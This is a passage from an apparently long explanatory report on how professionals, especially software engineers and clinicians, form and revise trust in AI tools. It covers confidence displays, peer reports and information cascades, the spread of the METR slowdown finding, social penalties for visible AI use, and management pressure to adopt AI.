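Another popular idea is to show professionals how confident the AI is. The radiologists' AI already did this by giving its predictions as probabilities, but the uncertain predictions still made the radiologists less accurate. A confidence display also doesn't help if the AI is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the model working alone gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong.

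More encouragingly, the same study found that with the model's support, its 11 radiologists were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. By the study's measures, the number whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy rose from two to eight. This is an improvement in resolution, which people need to decide which cases deserve a second look. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that AI can help doctors recognise their doubtful cases even when the AI's own confidence is a poor guide.

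Wang and colleagues showed 12 developers mock-ups of confidence markers on code and a dashboard of usage statistics. The developers liked the dashboard, and several thought that figures such as time saved would help them calibrate their trust. One said that seeing a productivity gain would make them depend on the tool more. Greater dependence would be good only if the figures were right and the developer had been relying on the tool too little. An acceptance rate, for example, also counts accepted code that contains bugs. The researchers collected opinions and did not measure whether the designs led to better decisions.

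In the algorithm-aversion experiments, feedback on the algorithm's errors drove people away from it, although it was the better forecaster. Letting people adjust the output works better against such under-reliance. Across three later studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. This increases reliance whether or not the algorithm is right, so it helps when the algorithm is better than the person but does not help people identify its mistakes. Slowing people down may reduce over-reliance. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures such as delaying the AI's answer encouraged people to think it through, but took up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

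Another approach is to have people combine their judgement with the AI's only on some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given the mistakes radiologists make, it would be best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, depending on the AI's prediction, and only a few to a radiologist with AI. Many more cases would be worth sharing if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The calculation leaves out the legal obstacles to automated diagnosis. It also needs good data on how the AI performs on each kind of case, and the researchers had 324 patients whom five specialists had already assessed. A software team that wanted to divide work between its developers and an agent in this way would need a similar record for its own tasks, and would have to update it whenever the model changed.

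## How colleagues' reports shape a professional's view of AI

Few teams record what their AI tools get right, so engineers who want to know more than they can learn from their own attempts usually ask other people or watch what they do. This is reasonable, because a colleague who has given an agent fifty jobs has probably seen it fail in ways that someone who has given it five has not. But her report is useful evidence only if she would have said something different had the agent been worse. It is less useful to people whose work is unlike hers, and it adds nothing for people who have already heard the same story from someone else.

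### What developers take from other people's accounts

In the summer of 2022, Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who program regularly and had read or posted about AI coding tools on sites such as Reddit, GitHub and YouTube (*It would work for me too*, 2022). The tools, which included GitHub Copilot, Tabnine and Kite, suggested code as the user typed. The researchers then showed mock-ups of new community features to 11 other developers.

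The interviewees wanted to watch somebody use a tool on a real, messy project with many files. One decided to try Copilot after seeing a YouTube video and thinking "that's how it would work for me too". A screenshot of one clever suggestion was much less persuasive. They also wanted to see a range of languages and tasks, failures as well as successes, and enough detail about the setup to try it themselves.

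Accounts of failure helped interviewees form realistic expectations. One saw a video of Kite doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and so never expected it to write a whole file. Another had read that Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly completed lines, and stopped using it in disappointment. The claim may well have been true, since line completions can add up to a quarter of a file, but it misled this reader about what the tool could do.

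The interviewees mostly decided whether a report applied to them by comparing the task with their own. One looked for evidence that somebody had already used Copilot for the same kind of job. Another read that Kite did badly in certain programming languages and decided to stick to one language. Several then tried to reproduce what they had read about, including the failures. This is a good habit, but one interviewee went further and considered disputed claims "misinformation" if nobody could verify them. That seems too strict, because posts often leave out the editor settings and surrounding code that produced the result, and a real failure may not recur on another machine.

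One interviewee, a developer, ignored bad reviews of functions they didn't need, but usually didn't try a tool if the bad reviews concerned the function they wanted. This saves time when the reviews are right, but a developer who skips the tool never finds out if they are wrong, so false bad reports should tend to last longer than false good ones.

### Votes and acceptance counts

The interviewees also missed having the votes and discussions that come with an answer on Stack Overflow. An accepted answer there has at least worked for the person who asked. But one interviewee pointed out that a thousand people may vote for code in which two or three security specialists have spotted a threat.

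The mock-ups added a similar feature to Copilot. Beside each suggestion, a developer could see how many other users had accepted, edited or rejected it, along with their votes and job titles. One participant liked the idea that 578 other people had seen the same snippet, and would "take advantage of it as well". Another said, in effect, that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with whether the code would cause a bug in their own program. A third often rejected suggestions because they were experimenting, so their rejections would have been mistaken for criticism. Participants most wanted to know the reason behind each decision and roughly how similar the other person's problem was to theirs.

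Cheng and colleagues conclude that online communities help developers build "appropriate trust", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that some developers use other people's experiences and votes when deciding what to trust. The researchers didn't measure developers' trust before and after reading a post, or check whether it came to match the tool's performance. They also recruited people who already took part in these communities, so the study leaves out developers who find them useless. And someone who already likes Copilot may look for videos in which it works, in which case the trust would come before the video.

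### Experiments with other people's ratings

Assigning ratings at random can show whether they affect trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group of 857 also saw what share of users had supposedly found each AI answer helpful. The shares were random numbers, between 65% and 95% for a favourable rating and between 5% and 35% for an unfavourable one.

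Participants scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five aspects of trust. The average score was 0.21 points lower with an unfavourable rating than with a favourable one, a real but small effect. Highlighting only the passages where the AI was unsure, instead of both the sure and the unsure ones, lowered trust by 0.34 points. The group that saw ratings trusted the answers about as much overall as a group that saw none, which suggests that favourable ratings raised trust slightly and unfavourable ones lowered it slightly.

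Whether a rating was good or bad made no significant difference to how long people spent on an answer or how often they clicked. So the ratings changed the trust people reported, with no clear change in how carefully they looked at the answers. The participants were members of the public reading strangers' opinions, but an engineer might pay more attention to a colleague whose judgement she knows.

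Seeing other people use AI may also matter apart from any rating. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people were more likely to regret going against the norm, and choosing AI made the regret worse. They were less averse to choosing AI when the experiment presented using it as normal. The same paper cites a 2018 finding that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did. This response may be reasonable, because a colleague's continued use also reflects how easy a tool is to set up and whether it fits the work, which an accuracy figure leaves out.

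### Colleagues' use at Microsoft

The largest study of professionals, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), uses records of what tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers did from January to April 2026. Each week, for every engineer who had never opened Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, the researchers recorded whether the engineer opened it that week and which of the engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks.

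Engineers were more likely to try the agent if their colleagues used it. Compared with having no such colleagues, the odds of trying it were:

- 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews had used it
- 82% higher if their direct manager had used it
- 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it.

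These are changes in odds. If 2% of engineers without such colleagues would try the agent in a given week, 216% higher odds mean about 6% of engineers with such colleagues would.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues say in their summary that first use "spread primarily through social networks". That is stronger than their data allow, and they acknowledge later that they can't separate the influence of peers from the tendency of similar engineers to work together. The pattern of results gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Engineers see the work of their review partners up close, and may hardly know most of the people under the same senior manager, yet the senior manager's group had much the stronger association. Similar projects, or a push from the senior manager, would produce that pattern even if nobody learned anything from a colleague. (A direct manager's use may likewise come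 with an instruction, and what people do to please their managers is a separate matter from what they believe.)

Random allocation of licences helps with this problem. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a field experiment in which firms gave out at least 50 licences for Microsoft's office assistant at random. The share of a worker's coworkers who had a licence only weakly predicted whether the worker used the assistant. All three estimates were positive, but only one was clearly different from zero. This test is imperfect too, because a coworker with a licence may never have opened the assistant, but it makes a very large effect of peers on adoption less likely.

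Colleagues seem to matter less once an engineer has tried the agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying with it if they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The odds of staying were 66% higher for engineers with many users under the same senior manager, and 22% higher for those whose own manager used it. Both increases are much smaller than those for trying the agent. This fits the idea that colleagues mainly get people to look at a tool, and people then judge it partly by how well it does on their own work.

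### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people can go wrong by following one another even if they reason perfectly and don't care what anyone thinks of them. In an informational cascade, someone who has seen other people's choices does best to copy them regardless of her own information.

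Suppose engineers at a company decide one after another whether to adopt a new coding agent. As far as they know at the start, it is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each has a private impression of it, perhaps from a short trial, and these impressions are right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier engineers chose but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. In this example, the agent is not worth adopting.

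1. Ana goes first and has only her own impression. There is a 30% chance that it is wrongly favourable, in which case she adopts the agent.
2. Ben can work out Ana's impression from her choice. If she adopted and his impression is also favourable, he adopts. If his is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. After Ana adopts, the chance that Ben does too is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.
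3. Chloe sees two adoptions. She knows that Ana's impression was favourable and that Ben's probably was. Even if her own is unfavourable, she should put the chance that the agent is worth adopting at 57%, so she adopts it.
4. David realises that Chloe would have adopted the agent whatever she thought of it, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and adopts it too, as does everyone after him.

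The chance that Ana and Ben both wrongly adopt the agent is 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. The chance that they both rightly reject it is 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and this starts a cascade of rejections. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two engineers. The chance of ending up in the wrong cascade is therefore 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. If *p* is the chance that an impression is right, the general formula is

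chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

The engineers would do far better if they pooled their impressions and went with the majority.

| Each impression is right | Wrong cascade | Majority of 25 impressions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 36.8% | 15.4% |
| 70% of the time | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| 80% of the time | 14.3% | 0.04% |

If 101 impressions are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Together, the engineers have enough information to judge the agent, but their choices reveal only the first few impressions. So someone who sees a hundred colleagues using the agent should be only 75% sure it is worth adopting, the same as if she had seen two.

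Each engineer in this example has a good reason to copy, because copying makes her right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied only on her own impression. But the people after her learn nothing from her choice.

### Do engineers fit the model?

Engineers differ from the people in the model in several ways, most of which make a lasting mistake less likely. The biggest difference is that engineers talk to each other. The developers Cheng and colleagues interviewed shared prompts, videos and examples of bad output, which is closer to pooling impressions than to watching each other's choices.

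A single report of a proper trial can break a cascade of any length, because the cascade rests on little evidence. Suppose a hundred engineers have adopted the agent in a cascade, and then someone who has tried it properly posts an account of how it failed. If her trial is as reliable as anyone else's impression, the next engineer should lower the chance that the agent is worth adopting from 75% to 57%. If that engineer's own impression is also unfavourable, the chance drops to 36% and she should reject the agent.

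Engineers can also change their minds. In the model each person chooses once, but an engineer who adopts a coding agent sees its work every day and can drop it. The Microsoft engineers' behaviour after their first try fits this pattern of revised choices better than it fits a permanent cascade. A cascade of rejections is harder to correct, for the same reason that false bad reports last.

New models disturb cascades as well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a group of 100 people who have settled on one choice when there is a 5% chance that the other has become better. That possibility is enough to make the next person go back to her own information. The group then has a more than 9% chance of switching, nearly twice the chance that the better choice has changed. AI companies release new models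 every few months, so shared opinions about coding agents should be short-lived, and some will change without good reason.

Another assumption of the model is that the agent is equally useful to everyone. In practice, the agent may help someone who writes web pages and be useless to someone who maintains a payment system. An engineer who knows this will give less weight to the opinions of colleagues with different jobs. This protects her from their mistakes, but she also learns less from their experience.

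Professionals may be too stubborn for cascades to form. In a study by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals discounted advice more than the public did. Stubborn people help those who decide after them, because their choices reveal more about their own impressions. Suppose that everyone who found the evidence evenly balanced followed their own impression instead of tossing a coin, and everybody knew it. If Ana and Ben both adopted the agent, their colleagues could then infer that both had formed favourable impressions. Under this rule, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to about 16%.

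Professionals don't always resist their peers' influence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. They also cite surgical fads, in which doctors relied on what their colleagues were doing.

Cascades seem most likely where engineers see only what others chose, as with a download count, a dashboard of who uses which agent, or news that a rival company has bought 5,000 licences. The acceptance counts in Cheng and colleagues' mock-ups would have the same weakness. If some of the 578 people accepted a snippet because hundreds of others already had, the count would overstate how many had judged the code for themselves.

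*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) draws the same distinction in a computer simulation of people who use an AI tool. When simulated users learned from their peers' experiences with the tool, they came to agree with one another but didn't become over-reliant. When seeing peers accept the tool's output made it feel normal not to check, unchecked use spread in a cascade. A simulation only shows what follows from its own rules, so this isn't evidence about how real engineers behave. But it does suggest that a team would do better to share what happened when people used an agent than how many people use it.

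### Ten reports from one demonstration

Pooling works so well in the table because the impressions are independent, but colleagues' reports often aren't. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent is equally likely to be worth adopting or not, and then hears ten colleagues praise it. If each colleague has tried it separately and is right 70% of the time, every report multiplies the odds in the agent's favour by 7/3, and ten reports bring them to about 4,800 to 1.

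Now suppose that all ten watched the same demonstration and are repeating what they saw. If the demonstration is as reliable as one colleague's trial, the odds that the agent is good should be only 7 to 3, or a 70% chance. She learns how the demonstration went from the first report. The other nine colleagues would say the same thing whether the agent was good or bad, so their reports shouldn't change her mind further. A colleague who saw the demonstration and then tried the agent on her own code would add new evidence, because her trial could have gone badly.

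One demonstration may be weaker evidence of what an AI agent can do than one trial. If a vendor records ten attempts and publishes the best, an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time will succeed at least once in 89% of such sessions. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost always do so. The better agent is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a successful video, and enthusiastic reports from ten colleagues who have seen that video add no further evidence.

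Most reports overlap without being copies of each other. If *n* colleagues estimate how much time an agent saves, their estimates are equally reliable, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten colleagues are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. With a correlation of 1, any number of colleagues is worth one.

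Colleagues can make the same error without copying one another. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought on average that AI had made them faster, when it had made them slower. If developers share a tendency to mistake ease for speed, asking a hundred more of them would make the average more precise but would not remove the error. Correcting a shared error requires timing the work.

A large group's opinion can also reflect only the impression of one respected engineer. Suppose that Ana's impressions are right 71% of the time, everybody else's are right 70% of the time, and everybody knows this. Ben should then copy Ana even when his own impression differs, and so should everyone after him. The company's choice depends entirely on Ana's impression, so it is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when nobody stood out. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ana "fashion leaders". They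 point out that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones. A team discussing a new agent could do the same by asking its most respected member to speak last.

### How the "19% slower" result travelled

METR's trial of 16 developers shows how a finding can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. The paper's title limits it to "Early-2025 AI" and "Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", but METR's own summary also said that "AI makes them slower", which is simpler and easier to repeat. A developer who saw that claim in ten different posts had still learned of only one trial.

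Practitioners quickly contested Becker and colleagues' result. On 12 July 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, wrote that he thought AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that most of the developers in the trial were still learning, since more than half of them were new to Cursor.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, had already replied to this idea on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He pointed out that earlier studies had found that AI made people faster even when they had no more experience with the tools than these developers. More than 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models, the only kind of experience most outside reviewers had worried about before the results came in. The experts who forecast the outcome knew how experienced the developers were and still expected a large speedup.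 Rush agreed that skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire might matter, and the trial couldn't test that. But very experienced users might also get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

Rush also warned that readers of the paper could easily find one factor that resonates and decide that it explains everything. Willison agreed but still singled out one factor, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

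This exchange was much more useful than a count of who believed the result, because Willison gave a reason that others could check and Rush answered it with facts that most readers of the headline didn't have. The argument about experience weakened further when METR's correction about a second experienced developer erased the apparent advantage of practice. Anyone who remembered only that an expert blogger had blamed inexperience wouldn't have known that the argument had weakened.

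In February 2026, METR said that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much. This update should have changed what people took from the trial. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, corrects posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure is only the estimate for the ten returning developers, and it was not clearly different from zero.

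The correction was itself slightly overstated. It describes developers as so reliant on AI that they won't work without it, but many of them had only held back some of their tasks. The post gets the main point right, but a reader who repeated this description would spread a new exaggeration.

News of the update also spread slowly, and anyone who had seen only the first result would still have thought METR's latest finding was "19% slower". *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says the original result had been "all over the place", gives the figure from memory as 20%, and mentions that its writer discovered METR's February update only some time after it came out. The post quotes METR's warning about its weak data and then describes the productivity gain as apparently "pretty significant".

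The slowness fits what Cheng and colleagues' interviewees described, since a developer who believes the original result has little reason to try newer tools. Her colleagues are also less likely to mention the update than the original result, because "AI makes developers slower" is a more surprising story than "we can no longer measure this reliably".

In July 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues still cited the figure in their review of earlier work, alongside experiments that had found gains and others that had found no difference. They used it fairly, giving the number of developers and treating it as one result among several. But their review doesn't mention the February update, so a Microsoft engineer who learned of the trial from their paper would know how small it was but not that METR had since changed its view.

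## How reputation and workplace pressure affect what professionals say and do

An engineer's colleagues and managers give her evidence about an AI tool, but they also judge her by what she says about it and whether they see her using it. Her private opinion of the tool, what she tells others and how much she visibly uses it can therefore all differ. She might think an agent writes better tests than she does, but tell her team that she only uses it for boilerplate. A colleague might think the same agent is useless, but start it every morning because the company counts logins. Surveys record what the two engineers say and company logs record what they do, so both sources could be misleading about what they think.

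### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold the opposite view, because they judge by what those others say and do in public.

Suppose ten engineers have tried a coding agent. Three like it and seven don't. The head of department, who is keen on it, asks what they think. The three who like it say so, four of the sceptics praise it too, and the other three sceptics keep quiet. Each quiet sceptic has heard seven of her nine colleagues praise the agent and none criticise it. She will probably conclude that almost none of them share her view, although six of the nine do.

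She would learn less from the praise if she knew how much of it was insincere. Everyone who likes the agent praises it, but so do four sevenths of those who don't, so praise is only 1.75 times as likely from someone who likes it as from someone who doesn't. If she first thought a colleague had a 50% chance of liking the agent, that colleague's praise should raise her estimate only to 64%.

Unlike in an informational cascade, nobody here has changed her mind, and an anonymous vote would reveal the seven sceptics at once.

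The same thing could hide AI use. Voss (2026) argues on a personal blog that nearly everyone gets help at work and almost nobody admits it, so people who use AI wrongly think that others don't. But Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80% of 1,006 US office workers surveyed said they were open with managers and peers about using AI. Some of the rest may be hiding it, and they may be right about how others would react.

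### The penalty for using AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested this in four experiments with 4,439 people in total, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Their 2024 poster on the earlier experiments, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, reports that employees expected to seem less competent, less diligent and lazier if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Other participants did judge AI users this way, compared with employees who had other help or none. The employees were therefore right at least about the direction of the effect, and more openness alone would not remove the penalty.

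In another of the experiments, participants chose whether to hire a candidate who used AI daily or one who never did. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired the AI users less often. The experiment had 1,667 participants, according to a chart reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2025). PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that the penalty disappeared when AI suited the task, which suggests it would be smaller for programming than for, say, writing a condolence letter. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes similar research, in which people criticised using AI for code or scheduling far less than using it for social tasks.

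Programmers do penalise one another for using AI, though. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the detailed results. On an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the author's competence 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%, or about 0.3 standard deviations. But they rated the code itself almost the same (7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it).

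Part of this penalty is reasonable. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI may have written much of it, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about her should be less sure that she is good. The penalty becomes unfair if her skill is already well established, or if the job is to produce good code by any means.

In spring 2026, Atlassian found a similar penalty outside programming. It showed 961 US office workers the same email summarising a business proposal, and told some of them that a colleague had used AI to write it. Those participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated AI users "10 times lazier". This presumably compares how many people in each group called the colleague lazy, a ratio that can be large simply because hardly anyone calls a colleague lazy who doesn't mention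 AI.

### Who pays the largest penalty

In the code experiment, using AI lowered women's competence ratings by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41. Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, told HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men face no penalty, but the figures in Çıtak's summary show that men's penalty was about half of women's. The difference between the two penalties is uncertain, because the test statistics imply that a gap this big would turn up by chance about 9% of the time if AI lowered men's and women's ratings equally. In another sign of unequal treatment, when AI had supposedly helped, reviewers credited male authors with 40% of the work and female authors with 35% for the same code.

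Acar and colleagues say that older workers also face a larger penalty. The experiment varied the author's gender but not age, so it can't show this. Their evidence on age seems to come from the same company's usage data and a separate survey, in which older engineers (those 32 or over) adopted the tool less and expected slightly more criticism for using it.

Studies disagree about whether the penalty depends on who uses AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that people see AI as covering for incompetence when the user belongs to a group they stereotype as less able. But PsyPost reports that the penalty in the experiments by Reif and colleagues did not depend on the employee's age, gender or job. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 members of the public judged fictitious advertisements for family doctors, and the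 penalty was also largely independent of who the doctor was.

The studies agree more about who imposes the penalty. Engineers who had not adopted the AI tool rated its users 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it showed no significant difference in their ratings. Men who had not adopted it were the harshest group, rating women who used it 1.79 points lower. The hiring experiment also found the reluctance among people who didn't use AI. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty nearly disappeared among participants who said their own workplace celebrated AI use.

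If using AI makes people more lenient about others using it, the penalty should shrink as AI spreads. But none of these studies assigned people to use AI or to work at a workplace that celebrates it. The people who still don't use AI in late 2026 may be the ones who object to it most, and some of them will be senior enough to decide on promotions.

### How doctors judge colleagues

Clinicians seem to be harsher than engineers. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American hospital system, to read about a doctor who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. Each clinician read one of three versions, assigned at random.

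| The doctor in the story | Clinical skill (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Does not use generative AI | 5.93 |
| Uses it to verify a decision | 4.99 |
| Uses it as the main tool for the decision | 3.79 |

The drop is about 0.6 standard deviations for verification and 1.5 for using AI as the main tool. The larger drop is hard to interpret because a doctor who lets AI lead the decision may really have weaker clinical skills. The smaller drop is more informative because it concerns a doctor who reaches a decision independently and then checks it with AI, which most people would call careful. The clinicians also saw some value in the technology, rating it 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, for helping to make assessments accurate.

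The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and another 123 started the survey without finishing it, so clinicians with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented. The survey ran in August and September 2024, when fewer doctors had used these tools. Members of the public were less critical in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, where 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI for diagnosis about 0.2 standard deviations less competent than doctors whose description didn't mention AI.

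### Whether the penalty changes behaviour

A penalty distorts adoption only if people act to avoid it. To test whether they do, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images.

1. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer.
2. A personnel specialist would review each worker's results, and the best workers would get an offer of more work at double the pay.
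3. For some workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how accurate they had been. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.
4. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist's instructions were to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Being observed also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no better at choosing when to follow the AI, so they gave up accuracy, and a better chance of further work, to look less dependent on it. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't help.

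Workers were right to fear that following the AI would count against them. Almog rehired workers and had them rate one another, with pay that depended only on picking an accurate partner. They still gave lower ratings to people who followed the AI more often. Adopting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

Almog thinks the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where employers are vaguer about what they reward. That may be true where AI has a bad reputation, but in a company that rewards AI use, the same visibility would presumably lead people to use it more.

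At the company in the code experiment, fear of the penalty seems to explain only a little of the low adoption. The company had installed the assistant on every engineer's computer and promoted it, yet after a year only 41% of 28,698 engineers had used it (43% of men and 31% of women). In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected hardly any penalty had adopted it, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But few expected a large one. When asked on a seven-point scale whether their manager would think less of their coding ability, women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75. Based on the survey's estimate of how adoption falls as this fear rises, that difference would lower women's odds of adopting by about 6%, but their actual odds were about 40% lower than men's. Some engineers may have been unwilling to admit the fear, but most of the gap probably has other causes.

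### Trust between open-source contributors

Reputation matters even more in open-source projects, where volunteers often know each other only through the code they submit. For *When AI Writes the Code*, Sokiyna, Herfurth and colleagues (2025) interviewed open-source developers and examined GitHub data and public discussions. They found that AI makes it harder to tell how competent a contributor is, and that newcomers suffer most because reputation protects established contributors. Developers also became less sure how far to trust themselves, and came up with new ways to evaluate contributions made with AI.

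A hypothetical example shows why newcomers lose more. Suppose half of all newcomers are skilled. Without AI, skilled newcomers submit a clean first change 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20% of the time, so a newcomer who submits a clean change has an 80% chance of being skilled. With AI, the rates rise to 90% and 70%, and that chance falls to 56%. For an established contributor whom the maintainers already consider 95% likely to be skilled, the chance after a clean change falls only from 99% to 96%.

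The maintainers in this example have lost an easy way to recognise good contributors. They aren't prejudiced against AI or newcomers, but a skilled newcomer now has to prove herself in some other way, such as by explaining her design choices in review. She also has a reason to hide her use of AI. If many newcomers hide it, maintainers will start to suspect every tidy change from a stranger, including changes written by hand.

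### Pressure to use AI

Many developers report the opposite problem, pressure from management to use AI. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey published in October 2026 by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. The 1,000 developers surveyed were in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, according to *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026).

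| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI use is becoming a formal performance metric | 58% |
| They use AI more than necessary, to meet their organisation's expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work | 47% |
| They worry that they could lose their job if they don't use AI | 37% |

The 52% figure doesn't support Sugue's suggestion that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it. The figure would include a developer who gets real help from an agent all week and runs it a few extra times before her performance review. The survey doesn't measure how much of anyone's use is meant to demonstrate adoption to management, and a metric that "is becoming" formal may not exist yet.

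The choice of questions also affects survey results. In June 2026, Adaptavist surveyed 240 developers about "vibe coding", or programming mostly by telling an AI what to build. XPR Media's *83% of developers are vibe coding* presents a much more positive picture of productive developers who want better coordination. Both pictures could be accurate, because a developer can find AI useful and still resent a quota.

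Other data fit the idea that AI use spreads downwards from managers. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees and finds that adoption follows the organisational hierarchy, with senior leaders ahead. Microsoft engineers were also more likely to try a coding agent if their own manager had used it. In both cases, employees may have been learning from their managers, obeying them or trying to please them. Makridis also finds that growth in use since 2024 came mostly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, which could reflect better tools or more pressure.

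### Whether the two pressures cancel out

Fear of looking incompetent makes adoption figures lower than they would be if nobody were watching. Some people avoid AI, as the Upwork workers did, and others use it but don't say so. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Pressure from managers makes the figures too high. Company logs avoid the under-reporting, but they count logins made only for show as use.

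How workplace pressure affects trust surveys depends on who might see the answers. If a manager who is keen on AI might see them, sceptics have a reason to overstate their trust. In an anonymous survey they can be honest, though some may rate the tool lower than they think it deserves because they resent having to use it. In Adaptavist's survey, 41% of developers said they would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could. People who worry about seeming dependent on AI may understate their trust in either kind of survey.

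Even if the two pressures cancelled out in the adoption figures, they would still distort the figures on trust. Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers would freely choose to use an agent, and 48 of those 60 trust it. Of the other 40, 8 trust it. Fear of looking incompetent then stops 15 of the willing engineers from using it, and a manager's target makes 15 of the unwilling ones start. If each 15 is typical of its group, the company still counts 60 users, but the number of users who trust the agent falls from 48 to 39. Trust among users drops from 80% to 65%, although no engineer has changed their mind. This could explain some of the high use and low trust in Stack Overflow's surveys, as could the sensible habit of using AI and checking its work.

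The pressure to hide AI use and the pressure to adopt it are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because they often affect different people. A woman whose reviewers don't use AI may hide that she does, while a man on the next team runs an agent he doesn't need because he is expected to use AI. As of late 2026, the pressure to use AI is probably stronger in software, so usage counts there are more likely to overstate willing use than to understate it. In medicine, the evidence suggests that the pressure to hide AI use is stronger, although the main study of how clinicians judge one another is two years old.

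## How researchers and forecasters revise their views of AI capability

Researchers and forecasters often put their views of AI in writing, with a number and a date. A written probability is harder to reinterpret later than a general feeling that agents are overhyped, so we can see when these people changed their minds and sometimes why. They also have reputations to protect, and a forecaster may cling to a prediction that made her well known. But their record shows fairly well how they respond to arguments, their own use of AI, published results, and testimony from people who have seen more than they have.

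### Short readings

Arguments alone don't seem to change experts' views much, at least when the arguments are short. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Each rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One statement was that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Another was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI.

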